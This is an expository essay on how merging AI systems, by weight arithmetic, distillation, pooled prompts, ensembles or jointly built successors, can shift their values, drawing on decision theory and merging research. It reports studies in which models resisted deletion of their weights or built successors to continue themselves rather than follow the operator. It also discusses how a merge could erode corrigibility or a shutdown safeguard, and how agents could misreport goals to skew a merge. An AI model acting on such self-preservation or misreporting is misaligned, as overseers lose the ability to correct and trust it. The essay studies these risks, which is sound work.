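# Value drift when separate AI systems are merged into one

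## What merging AI systems means and what counts as drift

Merging AI systems means combining two or more into one system that gives a single answer or takes a single course of action. Engineers mostly do this to improve performance. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 ways of combining language models and found that the combinations beat the models working alone in 61.0% of the settings tried. The systems that go into a merge are called its components, or its parents when the merge acts on their weights. They can differ in more than skill. One may refuse requests that another accepts, or carry instructions that contradict the other's. Value drift is a change in what a system pursues or favours, and for a merged system this change is measured against its components.

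### Where a model's values could sit

A large language model is a neural network that writes text a word or a piece of a word at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine which continuations it rates as likely. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how training sets the weights in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict how documents continue. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights so that the network's replies in a dialogue better fit their preferences. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

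Marks and colleagues describe pre-training as teaching the network to simulate many characters, and post-training as refining one of them, which they call the Assistant. The persona is that character's stable traits, tone and stated commitments. They leave open whether the persona accounts for everything the system does or the network has some agency outside it.

The system prompt is a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic intends for its Claude models, allows businesses that write system prompts to use them to supply instructions, a persona or information. An instance is one running copy of the model. Many instances of the same weights can run at once, each with its own context, which consists of the system prompt, the conversation so far and any notes saved from earlier conversations.

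An AI system's values can therefore be stored in at least three places: the weights, the instructions and the memory. Suppose a company's shop uses two assistants built on the same base model. The company fine-tuned the first to be blunt and instructed it in the system prompt to maximise sales. It fine-tuned the second to be cautious and instructed it to protect customers from bad purchases. The sales assistant's accumulated notes record which customers buy when pressed, and the protective assistant's notes record which customers came back to complain.

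If an engineer averages the two sets of weights, the merged assistant will mix bluntness with caution but inherit neither goal, because the goals were in the system prompts, not the weights. Its goal will be whatever someone writes into its new system prompt. Much of the confusion about merged values comes from assuming that a model's weights contain everything that shaped its behavior.

It isn't settled which of these things is the system whose values ought to survive. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) list five candidates for what a model's "I" might refer to (the weight file, the running process, the model family, the objective and the preferences) and state what would end each one. These criteria conflict when applied to a merge. Averaging ends both parents if each is its exact weights, since altered weights make a different individual, but ends neither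 if each is its model family. If the sales assistant is its objective, it survives as long as some system still pursues sales. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers another candidate, a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation. On that view, merging two instances would require joining their threads, whatever happened to the weights.

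Hao and Ho also showed that what a model identifies with affects its behaviour. For each candidate identity, they fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model is and contained no preferences or intentions. They then proposed ending one attribute of the model's deployment and counted refusals. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than versions without this training. The corresponding increases were 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the objective. The models gave multiple-choice answers to hypothetical scenarios, so the results show only what they say they would approve. Each variant was also trained only once. Still, two parent models may differ in a self-description that nobody thought of as a value, and merging can disrupt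 that too.

### Ways of combining systems

Feng and colleagues sort their 26 methods by what the models exchange: weights, next-word probabilities, finished text, or only the decision about which model should answer. The list should also include distillation, pooled instructions and jointly built successors.

Weight merging builds a new model by arithmetic on the weights of existing ones. In the simplest case, each weight in the new model is the average of the corresponding weights in its parents. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that this takes no further training, and that the result takes no more computation to run than one parent. The parents normally need the same architecture, and the method works far better when they were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, because corresponding parts of their networks then still have similar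 functions. Even so, plain averaging generally performs poorly, according to *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), partly because what one parent learned interferes with what the other learned. Because averaging combines weights rather than separate traits, an engineer can give one parent a larger share but can't choose to take honesty from one and manners from the other.

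Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more teachers. It mixes the teachers' behaviour on the questions in the training set, and because the student learns from outputs, the teachers' architectures need not match. Yang and colleagues describe FuseChat, which distils chat models of different designs into models with a common architecture and then merges the weights of those models. If two teachers give opposite advice on the same question, the student's training data contradicts itself, and the outcome depends partly on how many examples each teacher contributed and how those examples were filtered.

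Pooling leaves the weights unchanged and puts both sets of instructions, and perhaps both memories, into one context. The model then has to deal with conflicts between the instructions afresh in every conversation. This is the easiest merge to undo, since deleting the added text restores the old context. It is also the natural way to join two instances of the same model, which differ only in their instructions and memories.

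Other methods keep every component running. In logit fusion, one of the methods Feng and colleagues include, models with the same vocabulary each compute probabilities for the next word, and the system averages them before choosing. A sentence can therefore start as a sales pitch and end as a warning. A router instead passes each request to one model, though some variants switch models partway through an answer. The combined system still has a policy that neither component had, because the rule for choosing which model answers is now part of how it treats customers.

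In group deliberation the models exchange text. In a typical debate, each model answers alone, then revises after reading the others' answers. This repeats for a few rounds, and then one model writes the summary, which gives it a good deal of power over the result. Voting avoids the need for a summariser but, as Feng and colleagues note, works only for questions with a definite answer, which excludes most questions about values. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) lists another hazard of exchanging text: errors in one model's output spread to the others. Some groups are unequal by design. When one Claude instance directs others, Anthropic wants it to treat what the others send back as information rather than instructions.

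Finally, two agents could jointly build a successor without being combined themselves. The mixing would happen through the training data, objective and instructions they agree on for the new system. In the closest experiment, which had only one builder, Hao and Ho let a model configure its own successor. Models without identity training chose a successor that follows the operator in 96% of answers. Models trained to identify with their family, objective or preferences chose to make the successor their own continuation in 48%, 44% and 43% of answers, respectively. Two builders with that inclination and different objectives would have reason to bargain over the successor's design.

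### What "value" means here

Researchers use the word "value" loosely. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define the term and use preferences as a substitute. They object that this can reduce complex, culturally situated ideas to binary choices.

The objection has force for human values. But to compare a merged system with its components, it is enough to define a value as a consistent pattern of choices. This definition is close to the one in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), "systematic preferences", and involves no claim about inner experience. Saying that the protective assistant values customers' interests means that it picks the option that serves them across many different conversations.

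Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, show how to measure this. They asked a model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They define the model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

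Asking a model what it values may not reveal how it will choose. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared the value rankings that two models stated with the rankings implied by their choices in risky dilemmas. The correlation was slightly negative for both, at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The choices were also more consistent than the statements. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 for choices and 0.550 for statements, and GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. Both models are old by now, but the result is reason enough not to rely on a merged assistant's statement that it puts customers first.

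### Four things a merged system can do

Suppose customers ask the shop whether to buy a £15 warranty on a £20 kettle, and the sales assistant recommends it in 90 conversations out of 100 while the protective assistant recommends it in 10. After the merge, roughly four things can happen.

| Outcome | What the merged assistant does | Recommends the warranty in |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Gives mild, qualified advice that leans for or against by a little | about 50 of 100 |
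| Dominance | Pushes the warranty just as the sales assistant did | about 90 of 100 |
| Switching | Pushes it hard in some conversations and warns against it in others | about 50 of 100 |
| Behaviour found in neither | Tells customers that the kettle may catch fire and that the warranty is the safe choice | any number |

Compromise and switching produce the same rate, so they can be distinguished only by reading individual conversations. The difference matters considerably to customers. Switching may also depend on a cue such as writing style. If people who write casually get the sales pitch and people who write formally get the warning, a test that uses only one style will mistake switching for dominance.

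The fire story is hard to classify because neither parent frightened anyone. It combines the protective assistant's talk of danger with the sales assistant's goal of selling, a combination found in neither parent. Scoring each trait separately would show one parent dominating on tone and the other on goal, which makes the change look harmless, so the story also has to be scored as a whole.

There is some reason to take the fourth outcome seriously even without evidence from merges. Marks and colleagues discuss models that expressed a wish to harm people after being fine-tuned on insecure code. Their explanation is that training shifts the network towards the sort of character who would write such code, including that character's other traits. If merging two sets of weights also selects a character, that character need not resemble either parent model. This is a conjecture, and it applies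 only to merges that change weights.

### Drift from what?

Studies of drift usually compare a model with a single predecessor. Bhatia and colleagues compare two points in one training run. In one case, they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on real user conversations, and the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines dispositions as a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, and counts any change in them, measured against the model before the change, as drift.

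Even with one predecessor, the choice of baseline can reverse the finding. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports on simulated societies in which models played people with assigned value profiles. Drift was rare when each persona's whole history was compared with its first two conversations, occurring in 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas under the strict criterion. But comparison with the assigned profiles showed that the models had trouble keeping moderate personas moderate, and that many personas moved towards the same corner of the value map.

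A merged system has two or more predecessors, and they disagree. The sales assistant's 90 and the protective assistant's 10 are 80 points apart, so the merged assistant's distances from the two always add up to at least 80. At 50 it is 40 points from each, while at 90 it matches the sales assistant and is 80 points from the protective one. Because no result can match both, nobody can say whether the merged assistant has drifted until someone chooses a target to compare it with.

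Several targets are defensible. If the target is the average of the parents, a rate of 50 is perfect. If the shop has decided that customer protection overrides sales, the target is the protective assistant, and a rate of 50 is far off. A looser standard accepts any rate between those of the parents, so it would accept the fire story whenever its rate fell between 10 and 90. The target can also be set independently of the parents, for example by a rule that the assistant should recommend a warranty only when it costs less than the repairs it is likely to cover. Under that rule, both parents may have been wrong, and moving away from them could be an improvement. Whoever runs the merge should pick the target beforehand, because almost any result can be matched to some target afterwards.

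Drift is much easier to identify where the components agree. If neither assistant ever misstated a price and the merged one does, it has drifted from every target built from the components. Questions on which the components agree are the clearest test items available, but they are easy to overlook because the disagreements are more interesting.

The comparison also has to hold the conditions fixed. Models vary from one run to the next, so before attributing any gap to a change, Kaplan runs a null test, comparing a model with itself, which should show no difference. Settings can also hide a shift. He fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice of which up to three-quarters was subtly harmful. Its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice until step-by-step reasoning was switched off, when the same weights showed a shift that grew with the harmful share.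 In the shop's case, if the two parents ran with their own system prompts and the merged assistant runs with none, the measured gap may come more from the missing prompts than from the merge.

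## Theory: what happens to goals when two agents become one

Choosing a target for a merged system means deciding how much each component's goals should count. Theorists make this decision explicit by studying idealised agents. Each agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is. Nobody builds language models this way, but the idealisation helps separate changes caused by a faulty merge from changes that even a perfect merge would bring.

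### Building a third agent

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but brings agency costs, since the people who run the merged company may serve themselves instead of its owners. Dai (2008), in the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, argued that two AIs face the same choice but can largely escape the agency costs. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and assets. Each would only have to check during construction that the new AI would pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

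In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans can't count on those laws to protect them. Dai also argued that a corrigible AI, one that lets people shut it down or change it, seemingly couldn't merge with an AI that isn't corrigible in the same way. In a weighted average of the two AIs' goals, other goals could outweigh the commitment to accept shutdown, which people want to hold whatever else is at stake.

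The case for a weighted average rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that the parties and the merged agent all rank gambles by expected utility and assign the same probabilities, and that the merged agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever all the parties are. Then the merged agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the result for an agent that serves several principals. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering another's. When the principals share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities.

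The weights here are shares of influence, not neural network parameters. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine these weights or provide a common unit for the agents' utilities, and one agent's numbers mean nothing on another's scale. *Gains from trade*, an essay on bargaining between agents, therefore recommends that they fix a common scale before adding their utilities. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its own choices, but in a merger it gives that agent ten times the influence.

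### Thresholds and lotteries

Suppose agents A and B score three options from 0 to 10. X is A's favourite and worthless to B, Y is the reverse, and Z is a compromise. The table also includes a weaker version of Z.

| Option | A's score | B's score | Weighted sum, A's weight 0.5 | Weighted sum, A's weight 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
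| Weaker Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the stronger Z is available, the merged agent picks it as long as A's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, which includes equal weights. The weighted sum for X is 10 times A's weight, while the sum for Z is 6 whatever the weights are. Once A's weight passes 0.6, the agent picks X and B's score falls from 6 to 0. Moving A's weight from 0.59 to 0.61 therefore changes the agent's choice, even though a larger move from 0.45 to 0.55 does not. If there were many options between X and Z, the choice would change in smaller steps. Experiments on merged network weights have also found a sharp change in behaviour, though its cause may be different.

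Now suppose only the weaker Z is available. No weights select Z, because either X or Y always has a weighted sum of at least 5. Z is also the worse choice, since a fair coin toss between X and Y gives each agent 5 on average, which is more than Z gives either of them. But at equal weights X, Y and every lottery between them tie at 5, so the merged agent has no reason to toss the coin, and at any other weights it picks one agent's favourite. If A and B want to share the gains, they have to write the lottery into their agreement.

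Dai encountered this problem within two months of the original proposal. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and nothing otherwise. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. It would accept only a merger that gave it close to a 50% chance. But an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to the better of the two. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into one that standard decision theory counts as irrational.

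The same even-handed bargain between A and B could produce different test results depending on when the toss takes place. If A and B toss once, at the merge, and follow the result for good, the merged agent will look exactly like one of its components, and a tester will record dominance. If the merged agent tosses at every decision, the tester will record switching.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

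Harsanyi's theorem applies only when the agents share beliefs. Dai's first post dealt with differing beliefs by averaging them along with the utilities, and the second showed that this can lead to bad decisions. In its example, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units of utility to each. Trying a combination costs $1, which would otherwise buy 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. On its own, each AI would try its combination, because it expects 2.7 units from doing so. A merged AI with averaged beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance of being right. It expects only 1.35 units from trying either one, less than the 2 units the dollar would buy, so it leaves the safe alone.

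Critch and Russell show how parties with different beliefs can do better by betting against each other. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour for its own sake. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. A robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can't follow this policy. It halves the cake while Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to one person whatever the colour.

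The bet gives Alice and Bob 30 units in total, whatever the colour turns out to be, while halving the cake gives them 40. An outsider who cared equally about both of them would therefore halve the cake, regardless of the outsider's own belief about the colour. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because each expects to win.

Critch had already derived the general rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), and Desai, Critch and Russell published a further paper on the approach in 2018. The derivation has two steps. Because an agent can choose between policies by lot, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs before the agent has observed anything. Each of those expectations is itself a sum over everything the agent might observe, in which an observation counts in proportion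 to the probability that the party gave it. So once the agent has made observation *o*, it must choose the action that maximises

*w*(A) × *P*(A, *o*) × *E*(A, *o*) + *w*(B) × *P*(B, *o*) × *E*(B, *o*)

Here *w* is a party's starting weight, *P* is the probability it gave to *o* in advance, and *E* is the utility it expects from the action after *o*. Each party's influence is now its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened.

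Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, and an event occurs that A had given a probability of 0.9 and B had given 0.3. Multiplying each agent's weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives A a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25. A second event with the same probabilities would change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1.

Given a choice between X, Y and the stronger compromise Z, the merged agent would have chosen Z before the event. After the event, A's weight is above 0.6, so the agent chooses X. If the event had not occurred, B's weight would have been 0.875, because B gave that outcome a probability of 0.7 and A gave it only 0.1. The agent would then have chosen Y. Both A and B would still agree to this arrangement, because A expects a score of 9 from it and B expects 7, while Z offers each of them only 6.

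Both parties agreed to this drift in advance. A tester who compared the agent only with its starting weights would report that B's values had faded, but checking the agent against the agreement would show that it was behaving as it should. The weights move as a person's confidence in two rival theories would, except that each theory has a goal attached. Critch suggests that a human who behaved roughly like this might feel they were finding the answer to a moral question by observing the world. But B lost influence because it made a bad prediction, which is no evidence that its goals were bad.

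The fairness of the arrangement depends on the starting weights. Critch points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal, and that the theorem doesn't account for what each could get by walking away. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she ought to learn from him before betting, perhaps giving up some weight in exchange. Critch and Russell add that the agreement lasts only if the parties still honour it after losing their bets. Two countries that share an AI might fall out after one loses a bet. Components that no longer exist after a merge can't back out, so their agreement would be more likely to last.

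Differences in patience can also shift the weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that the merged agent's rewards have to depend on history as well as on the present situation. To see why, suppose A values each year's results at half those of the year before, B values them at nine tenths, and the two start with equal weights. After three years, A's share of the weight is down to about 0.15. The more patient agent's goals come to dominate, even if the two agree about every fact.

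### Committees that need unanimity

A merged system needn't have a single ranking of outcomes. It could keep both components and act only when neither objects. John Wentworth defended this model in his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, using financial markets as the main example. A system whose components can all veto its actions has incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of options it prefers neither. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent system would choose whichever option gained a small bonus, while a component with a veto might still object to that option.

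If A and B each hold a veto over moves between X, Y and the stronger Z, every move makes one of them worse off, so the committee keeps whatever it starts with. Two committees with identical members can then permanently behave in opposite ways because one started at X and the other at Y. To predict what a merged system does, a tester would therefore need to know its starting point as well as compare it with its components. Wentworth argued that nobody can exploit such a committee by leading it through trades that leave it worse off, even though it maximises no utility function.

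In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdrew the claim that such a committee could do no better. They imagine themselves choosing a pizza together. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They can therefore end up with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni.

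A contract signed before any offers arrive can fix this. Under the contract, John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni with some other probability. If they set the two probabilities correctly, they get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often and anchovy as often as before, so both gain. Members who keep signing such contracts will eventually close all the gaps that matter, and the committee will become a single utility maximiser. Which one it becomes depends on the random draws and on how the members bargain.

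Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their own argument. For instance, it assumes that the members expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no pair of probabilities that both find attractive, though bets or insurance might solve this. A comment on *Why Not Subagents?* makes a more basic criticism. It accepts that a committee can do badly if any member vetoes every immediate loss, but says the argument leaves out other ways of making decisions with incomplete preferences. A committee could instead remember the options it has turned down and refuse to finish with anything worse than one of them. It would avoid the bad result without ranking anchovy against mushroom. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that committees must become single agents. They may do so if the members can make binding contracts and have no better rule available.

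Wentworth and Lorell took up the dispute because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AIs that don't resist being shut down. If components can reach a complete ranking by making contracts with each other, a merger might remove that safeguard without anyone intending it. This differs from Dai's worry, which was that corrigible AIs couldn't merge at all.

### Merging whole minds

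In the models above, A and B know what they want and bring those wants into the merger unchanged. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) considers a messier case, the merging of human minds through artificial connections between brains or between digital copies of brains. Sotala and Valpola knew how speculative this was. Implants at the time provided hundreds of connections to a brain, whereas the brain's two hemispheres communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Their paper offers no experiment on merged preferences, but it describes ways for values to change that the utility models leave out.

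Two minds may share a preference only at a rough level. In one of the paper's examples, both want to promote communism. After they merge and study it together, they find that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism, or one of them decides that communism doesn't work. In these cases the disagreement was hidden before the merge, or new knowledge created it. Sotala and Valpola also expect that merging could produce new preferences that nobody could have anticipated, even where the core preferences were the same. They think longer and deeper integration might reduce such conflicts, but note that individual humans already live with plenty of contradictory preferences.

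They also ask whether minds could share memories and skills without sharing desires. If so, a group of minds might share nearly all their knowledge and differ only in their ultimate goals. Merging the memories of the shop's two assistants shows why this could be difficult. A file that records which customers buy when pressed contains only facts, but whoever chose those facts was trying to sell. A merged assistant using the file will find it easier to push a sale than to judge whether the customer needs the product.

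Values could also shift across a population of minds. Sotala and Valpola expect minds that don't care about preserving their own identity to merge more readily. If merging brings a competitive advantage, these minds could come to dominate, and concern for personal identity would become rarer. This could happen even if every merger preserved the other values of the minds involved.

### Agents that can't state or prove their goals

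Current AI systems don't contain a utility function that an engineer could take out and average. Researchers have fitted utility functions to language models' choices, but a fitted function summarises behaviour and isn't a separable part of the network. Dai answers that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. Dai also thinks self-improving AIs are likely to end up with some stable, explicit representation of their values, because this would protect them from manipulation and make coordination easier.

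The claim about self-improving AIs is a forecast, and it doesn't help with the systems people merge now. Joint construction is a better answer because nobody has to write down a formula. But without a formula's scores and weights, the builders can't work out the threshold between a compromise and a complete win for one side, and they may learn what bargain they struck only by watching how the successor behaves.

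Even agents with explicit goals have reasons to misreport them. Suppose A's weight is 0.55 and the options are X, Y and the stronger Z. If both agents are honest, the merged agent chooses Z, because its weighted sum is 6 and X's is 5.5. If A claims that Z is worth only 4 to it, the sum for Z drops to 4.9, the merged agent chooses X, and A gets 10 instead of 6. Critch warns that parties may also exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, or misstate their beliefs, and leaves designing a system that rewards honesty to future work. Sotala and Valpola imagine someone sabotaging an enemy's merger by creating a flawed mind to join it.

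Dai's argument about verification covers only the new AI's goals. By inspecting the new AI during construction, A and B could confirm that it will pursue the function they agreed on. Neither could confirm that the other had been truthful about the goals that went into it. Even the inspection is hard for a trained neural network, because nobody can yet reliably read a network's goals from its parameters. Putting Dai's proposal into practice would require evidence of both what each component really pursues and what the successor will pursue.

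The theorems assume that the merged agent is coherent. If it maximises expected utility and leaves no gain that both parties could have had, its goal must be a weighted sum of the parties' goals, and the weights must change when the parties' predictions differ. A network made by averaging the parameters of two others need not meet those conditions. An agent that maximises a weighted sum, with some weight on each party, never picks an option that both parties score lower than an available alternative. An averaged network can pick such an option, depending on how training changed the parameters of each original network.

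## Weight merging: how the training of two models interferes

Fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights slightly. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights gives a list of these changes, which researchers call a task vector. Most weight-merging methods combine the parent models' task vectors and add the result to the base model's weights. They differ mainly in how they treat a weight that fine-tuning changed differently in the two parents.

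### How the methods combine the changes

Task arithmetic, the simplest method, multiplies each task vector by a number, the merge coefficient, and adds up the results. For models A and B, fine-tuned from the same base,

merged = base + *a* × *t*(A) + *b* × *t*(B)

where *t* is a model's task vector, and *a* and *b* are the merge coefficients. If the coefficients add up to 1, the result is a weighted average of the two models, and 0.5 each gives the plain average. They don't have to add up to 1. With both at 1, the merged model receives each parent's changes in full. A negative coefficient subtracts what a parent learned, which engineers sometimes use to remove an unwanted behaviour.

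Suppose the shop's blunt and cautious models have only four weights each. The first two rows of the table show how fine-tuning changed each weight, in ten-thousandths. The other rows show the change each method would add to the base model.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt model's task vector | 6 | 8 | −1 | 4 |
| Cautious model's task vector | 4 | −6 | 5 | 0 |
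| Plain average | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Task arithmetic, both coefficients 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| SLERP, halfway | 8.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| TIES, keeping the three largest changes | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| DARE, one random draw | 6 | −6 | 5 | 4 |
| DARE, another random draw | 4 | 8 | −1 | 0 |

The interference occurs at weight 2. Training raised it in one model and lowered it in the other, so averaging leaves a change of 1 and preserves very little of what either model learned there.

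SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, comes from computer animation, where it turns an object smoothly from one orientation to another. Averaging two arrows that point in different directions gives a shorter arrow, and SLERP avoids this by moving along an arc between them. If *Ω* is the angle between the arrows and *s* is the share of the way from A to B, then

merged change = [sin((1 − *s*)*Ω*) / sin *Ω*] × *t*(A) + [sin(*sΩ*) / sin *Ω*] × *t*(B)

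The two task vectors in the table have lengths of about 10.8 and 8.8, and the angle between them is about 108 degrees. Their plain average has a length of only 5.8, while the SLERP midpoint has a length of 9.9. Both results point in the same direction, though, so the change to weight 2 is still small compared with the others. Applying SLERP to the full weights instead of the task vectors gives almost the same result as a plain average, because the full weight vectors of two models fine-tuned from the same base model have almost the same direction.

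TIES stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", the three steps that *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposed for dealing with the disagreement. The first step resets each model's smallest changes to zero, and the standard recipe keeps only the largest 20%. In the table, TIES keeps three of the four, which removes the blunt model's −1 on weight 3. The second step adds up the surviving changes to each weight and takes the sign of the total. On weight 2 the total is 8 − 6 = 2, so the sign is positive. The third step averages only the changes that have the chosen sign and ignores the zeros. This drops the cautious model's −6, so the merged model gets the full 8.

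If the cautious model's change had been −9 instead of −6, the merged model would have got −9. When the two models' changes to a weight conflict, TIES therefore keeps the larger change in full instead of compromising, so the merged value jumps when the other change becomes the larger one. The idealised merged agent's choice jumped in a similar way at its threshold. With TIES, however, the larger change can come from the blunt model on one weight and the cautious model on the next, so the merged model is not guaranteed to behave like either of them.

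*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which sets each change in the task vectors to zero with probability *p* before merging and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − *p*). In the table, *p* is 0.5, so about half the changes become zero and the rest double before an engineer averages the two vectors. One random draw leaves weight 2 at −6 and another leaves it at 8. Over many draws, the mean result would equal the plain average. In a real layer, thousands of weights feed each output, so most of this random variation should cancel out, and Yu and colleagues give a rough proof that a layer's expected output stays the same.

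In their experiments, they could drop 90% of the changes in a task vector, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on the fine-tuned model's performance. Without the rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% already did noticeable harm. Dropping changes helps with merging because two thinned vectors rarely change the same weight. If each keeps a random tenth of its changes, they overlap on only about 1% of the weights.

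*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tried DARE on four specialist versions of a small decision-making model. Dropping 90% of the weight changes without rescaling the rest left the merged model with 22% of the specialists' gains on average. Summing all the changes with coefficients of 0.25, which is the same as averaging the four models, kept 52%.

### Why averaging works at all

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually doesn't produce a usable network. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks may therefore compute the same function with their units in different orders, and averaging their weights would blend unrelated units. Fine-tuning both networks from a shared base avoids this mismatch.

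The parents also have to be close together in the loss landscape. Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly its outputs match the training examples. Researchers picture the loss as height in a landscape where each weight is a direction. Fine-tunes of one base tend to end up in the same valley, so the loss stays low along the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the highest loss anywhere on that line minus the loss of the worse parent. If the barrier is zero, no weighted average of the two models has a higher loss than the worse parent.

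Song and Zheng give a bound on the damage for a loss that changes smoothly:

loss of the average − mean loss of the parents ≤ (*K*/8) × (distance between the parents)²

*K* limits how sharply the loss landscape can curve. Doubling the distance between the parents quadruples the worst-case increase in loss, so parents that have moved only a little from a shared base are safer to average. The bound is much less reassuring for parents with opposed aims. The blunt model has a high loss on examples of cautious advice, so the mean of the parents' losses, which the bound uses as its benchmark, is already high. The averaged model could therefore satisfy the bound and still have lost much of the caution.

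Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, doubt that a shared valley explains everything, because plain averaging competes so well with far more elaborate methods. They studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B that specialised in subjects such as maths, code and instruction following. They used statistics recorded by the training software to estimate how steeply each model's loss rises when a given weight changes, and found very similar patterns across the models. They argue that the models' overall geometry is already compatible, and that most of the interference comes from small weight changes that hardly affect the model they were trained into but disrupt another one.

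### How the changes collide

Interference occurs when a merged model loses something one parent learned because another parent's changes cancel, swamp or disturb it. The most obvious cause is a sign conflict, where one parent's training raised a weight and another's lowered it. Yadav and colleagues took eleven fine-tuned models, kept only the largest fifth of each one's changes and counted these conflicts. They found some even between just two models, and even among models trained on the same task. The more models they added, the more conflicts they found.

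Merging lowered scores sharply. Separate fine-tuned versions of T5-Large, a language model that is now old and small, scored 88.8 on average on their own tasks. Merged into one model, they scored 59.6 with plain weight averaging, 73.3 with task arithmetic and 76.9 with TIES. A single model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1, so one network could evidently hold all the skills, and the merge itself caused the loss.

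Researchers have measured interference almost entirely on skills and styles of output, so their results bear on values only by analogy. If a merge can destroy a skill that nothing opposed, it could presumably also destroy a commitment that both parents shared. However, values can conflict in ways that these skills don't. A network can be good at both maths and code, but it can't both recommend and discourage the same warranty. Where the parents' values conflict, joint training would face the conflict too, and no fix to the merging method would remove it.

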